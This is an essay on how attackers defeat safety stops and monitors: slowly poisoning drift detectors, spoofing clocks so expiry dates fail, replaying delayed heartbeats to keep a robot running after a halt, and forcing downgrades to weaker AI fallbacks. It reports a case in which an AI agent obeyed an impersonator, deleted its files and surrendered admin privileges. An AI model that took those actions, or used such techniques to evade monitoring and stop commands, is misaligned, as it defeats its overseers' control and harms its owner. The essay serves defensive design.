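In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that looked for unusual traffic in a large computer network and regularly relearned what was normal from recent data. Their simulated attacker added slightly more useless traffic each week. The detector gradually accepted the extra traffic as normal, and then missed many more of the attacks it was meant to find.

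The monitor is vulnerable because it compares each week with the week before. If it compared every week with the period when the robot was approved, it would raise an alarm in the second week, when the error had grown by 10.25%. But a fixed baseline also reacts to harmless changes, such as the seasons. Somebody then has to approve a new baseline, and should base that decision on fresh tests because the attacker may have changed the recent data.

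Even with a fixed baseline, an attacker can cause small deviations undetected, because any monitor must tolerate them to avoid constant false alarms. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina et al., 2016) therefore proposes judging a detector by how much damage an attacker can do without triggering it.

For example, if a water tank's monitor tolerates an unexplained rise of one millimetre a minute, an attacker can raise the level by six centimetres an hour without being detected. A tank with 30 centimetres to spare would overflow after five hours. Somebody must check the level in another way at least every few hours, or the tank needs an independent float switch that cuts off the pump. The switch costs little, but it protects only against overflow.

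Expiry dates help here because deceiving a monitor does not postpone them. If the robot's approval expires after 30 days and a new test uses images the attacker could not influence, the test should reveal the accumulated error.

### False time

Expiry dates are vulnerable because they depend on a clock. Most computers set their clocks from an internet server, traditionally through a protocol that did not authenticate the server's reply. In *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (2015), Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit this to shift a computer's clock and so undermine other protections, including certificates.

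If an attacker sets a computer's clock back by a year, the computer will accept a certificate that expired last month. A revocation list may not help, because issuers can remove a revoked certificate from their lists after it expires, on the assumption that computers will reject it for being out of date.

Setting a clock forward can be just as useful to an attacker. For a limited period, browsers store rules that require encrypted connections to certain websites. In 2014 the security researcher Jose Selvi showed that a false future date could make these rules expire, after which the browser might accept an unencrypted connection. Because an expired restriction gives an attacker more freedom, it is safer to let permissions expire and keep restrictions in force until somebody removes them.

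A wrong date can also trigger the safe mode widely. In March 2022 a supplier's software update caused date errors in Polish traffic control centres. According to NIK, the failure led to 457 cancelled trains and 128,579 minutes of delay, about 30 times the delay from all the unauthorized radio-stop signals in the audit's table. The failure was an accident, but an attacker who could corrupt the date in the same centres might cause the same disruption.

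Network Time Security, an internet standard since 2020, lets a computer verify that the time comes from the server it asked. Adoption has been slow. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, began to use it by default only in October 2025.

The standard leaves two gaps. A computer verifies the time server by checking its certificate, which has an expiry date, so the computer's clock must already be roughly correct. An attacker can also delay a genuine reply. The computer calculates the time as if messages took equally long in both directions, so delaying the reply by one second shifts its clock by half a second. This error hardly matters for a daily permit, but it does for a heartbeat that must arrive within three seconds.

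A protected local clock lets a robot detect most false times sent by a server. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 50 parts per million drifts by about 4.3 seconds a day, so a robot whose clock was set correctly yesterday can reject a server time that is six hours behind. If the robot loses power and its clock battery is dead, it has no local time to compare with the server's and should stay parked until somebody sets the clock.

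A lease stated as a duration, like those of Gray and Cheriton, needs only a timer, so a false date cannot extend it. The lease must end when the system restarts, or an attacker could reset the timer by cutting the power.

### Old heartbeats that still look new

Heartbeats protect against jamming better than stop commands do, because the robot enters its safe mode when they stop arriving. An attacker who wants the robot to keep driving has to supply heartbeats after the control room has stopped sending them. Signing the heartbeats prevents forgery, and numbering them prevents the robot from accepting one twice, but an attacker can still delay them.

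Suppose the control room sends one signed, numbered heartbeat a second, and the robot enters its safe mode after three seconds without one. An attacker who controls the link delivers the heartbeats in order, but only one every two seconds, and stores the rest. After ten minutes, the attacker has delivered 300 heartbeats and stored 300. If the control room then stops sending heartbeats to halt the robot, the attacker can keep it running for another ten minutes by delivering the stored ones at the same rate.

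The robot accepts the stored messages because each one is genuine, unused and in the right order. To prevent this, the robot can send a new random number each time and accept only a signed reply that contains that number and arrives within three seconds. Nobody can store such a reply in advance. This method needs a working link in both directions, so it will cause more needless stops than a one-way heartbeat.

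### Capturing the renewal or the fallback

An intruder who takes over the service that signs renewals can keep a captured agent running, or stop every agent that depends on the service.

Requiring signatures from two of three separate services reduces both risks. If each service has a 1% chance of being controlled by an intruder, the chance that an intruder controls at least two is about 0.03%. The same calculation applies to services that are out of order. As with the reactor's channels, this holds only if no single attack can reach all three.

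Sometimes a manufacturer controls the fallback. *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* (Zubrzycka-Wasil) describes 30 Polish trains that would not run after a competitor of their manufacturer serviced them. Hackers hired by the competitor found software that could immobilize a train after more than ten days at certain locations, which matched rival repair workshops. They suspected the manufacturer of doing this deliberately, which it has denied. If the hackers are right, the trains' stop function protected the manufacturer's business interest, and the operator needed outsiders to discover this.

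An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback because it is weaker than normal operation. In 2014 Google researchers described POODLE, an attack on encrypted web connections. When a connection failed, browsers tried again with an older form of encryption so they could still reach outdated servers. An attacker could interrupt the connection to cause this fallback, then exploit a flaw in the older encryption. Browser makers ended the problem by removing the older encryption, which cut off the servers that still needed it.

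AI systems' fallbacks can create the same incentive. Trustly's last fallback is a small fraud model that performs much worse than the main one. A fraudster who could make the other models unavailable would face much weaker fraud detection, just as a thief who blocks a browser's revocation check benefits from soft fail. A payment company could limit the fallback to small payments, but honest customers making large payments would then have to wait during an outage, including one caused by an attacker.

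### Who may give the order to stop

Authentication protects against forged stops but can prevent a bystander from stopping a machine in an emergency. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority avoided publicizing its buttons for fear of pranks and put up prominent signs only after a rider had died. A visible button does not guarantee that people will use it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

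On British railways, a passenger alarm applies the brakes when the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. This compromise limits the harm from misuse, which is common. One operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018. But passengers may think that nobody has noticed the alarm. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little response, and about thirteen of them then climbed out onto the track.

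At California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge may order one, because stopping a refinery abruptly can itself cause an accident.

A stop command that anyone can issue is even riskier if it can do more than stop the system. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. The shutdown alone would have been a nuisance, but the other two actions did lasting damage and should have required proof of identity.

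A reasonable rule would let anyone pause a single machine briefly, if pausing is safe there, and require authentication to extend the pause, stop a whole fleet or delete anything. A passer-by could then pause the delivery robot by pressing a button, but could not halt every robot in the city. California's emergency order to clear driverless cars from an area affects many vehicles, so a company should verify who sent it.

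Perez also examined reports of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded. Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, which suggests that stops are often missing when people need them. But like the robotaxi records, such reports leave out the stops that prevented all harm.

The rules for resuming determine how much an attacker gains from a false stop. If an operator needs ten minutes to inspect and restart the robot, six false stops an hour can keep it parked all day. If the robot restarts by itself after one minute, an attacker needs 60 an hour and is easier to catch, but the robot may drive off while a real danger remains. A robot could restart automatically once or twice if its own sensors show a clear path, and then wait for a person. Further alarms should still stop it, or an attacker could use false alarms to disable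 the real ones.

Regulators have given little attention to how AI systems should stop and resume. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other AI governance documents and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully explained when a system may resume.

The table shows how the three triggers can fail under attack. The last row adds stop commands for comparison.

| Trigger | How an attacker forces a trip | How an attacker blocks or delays one | How an attacker captures renewal or fallback | Main defence | Cost |
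|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry at a set time | Moves the clock forward | Moves the clock back | Steals the key that signs new dates | Protected clock, authenticated time | A device that loses its clock must wait |
| Runtime monitor | Creates false signs of danger, such as a cone on the hood | Reprograms the monitor or stays below its threshold | Triggers a switch to a weaker model | Independent sensor, settings the system cannot change | More equipment and slower updates |
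| Missing lease renewal or heartbeat | Jams the link or shuts down the sender | Replays or delays old messages | Steals the sender's key | Signed replies to fresh random numbers | Two-way link, more needless stops |
| Stop command | Forges the command | Jams the link | Impersonates an authorized person | Authentication, with a brief local pause open to anyone | Some false stops remain possible |
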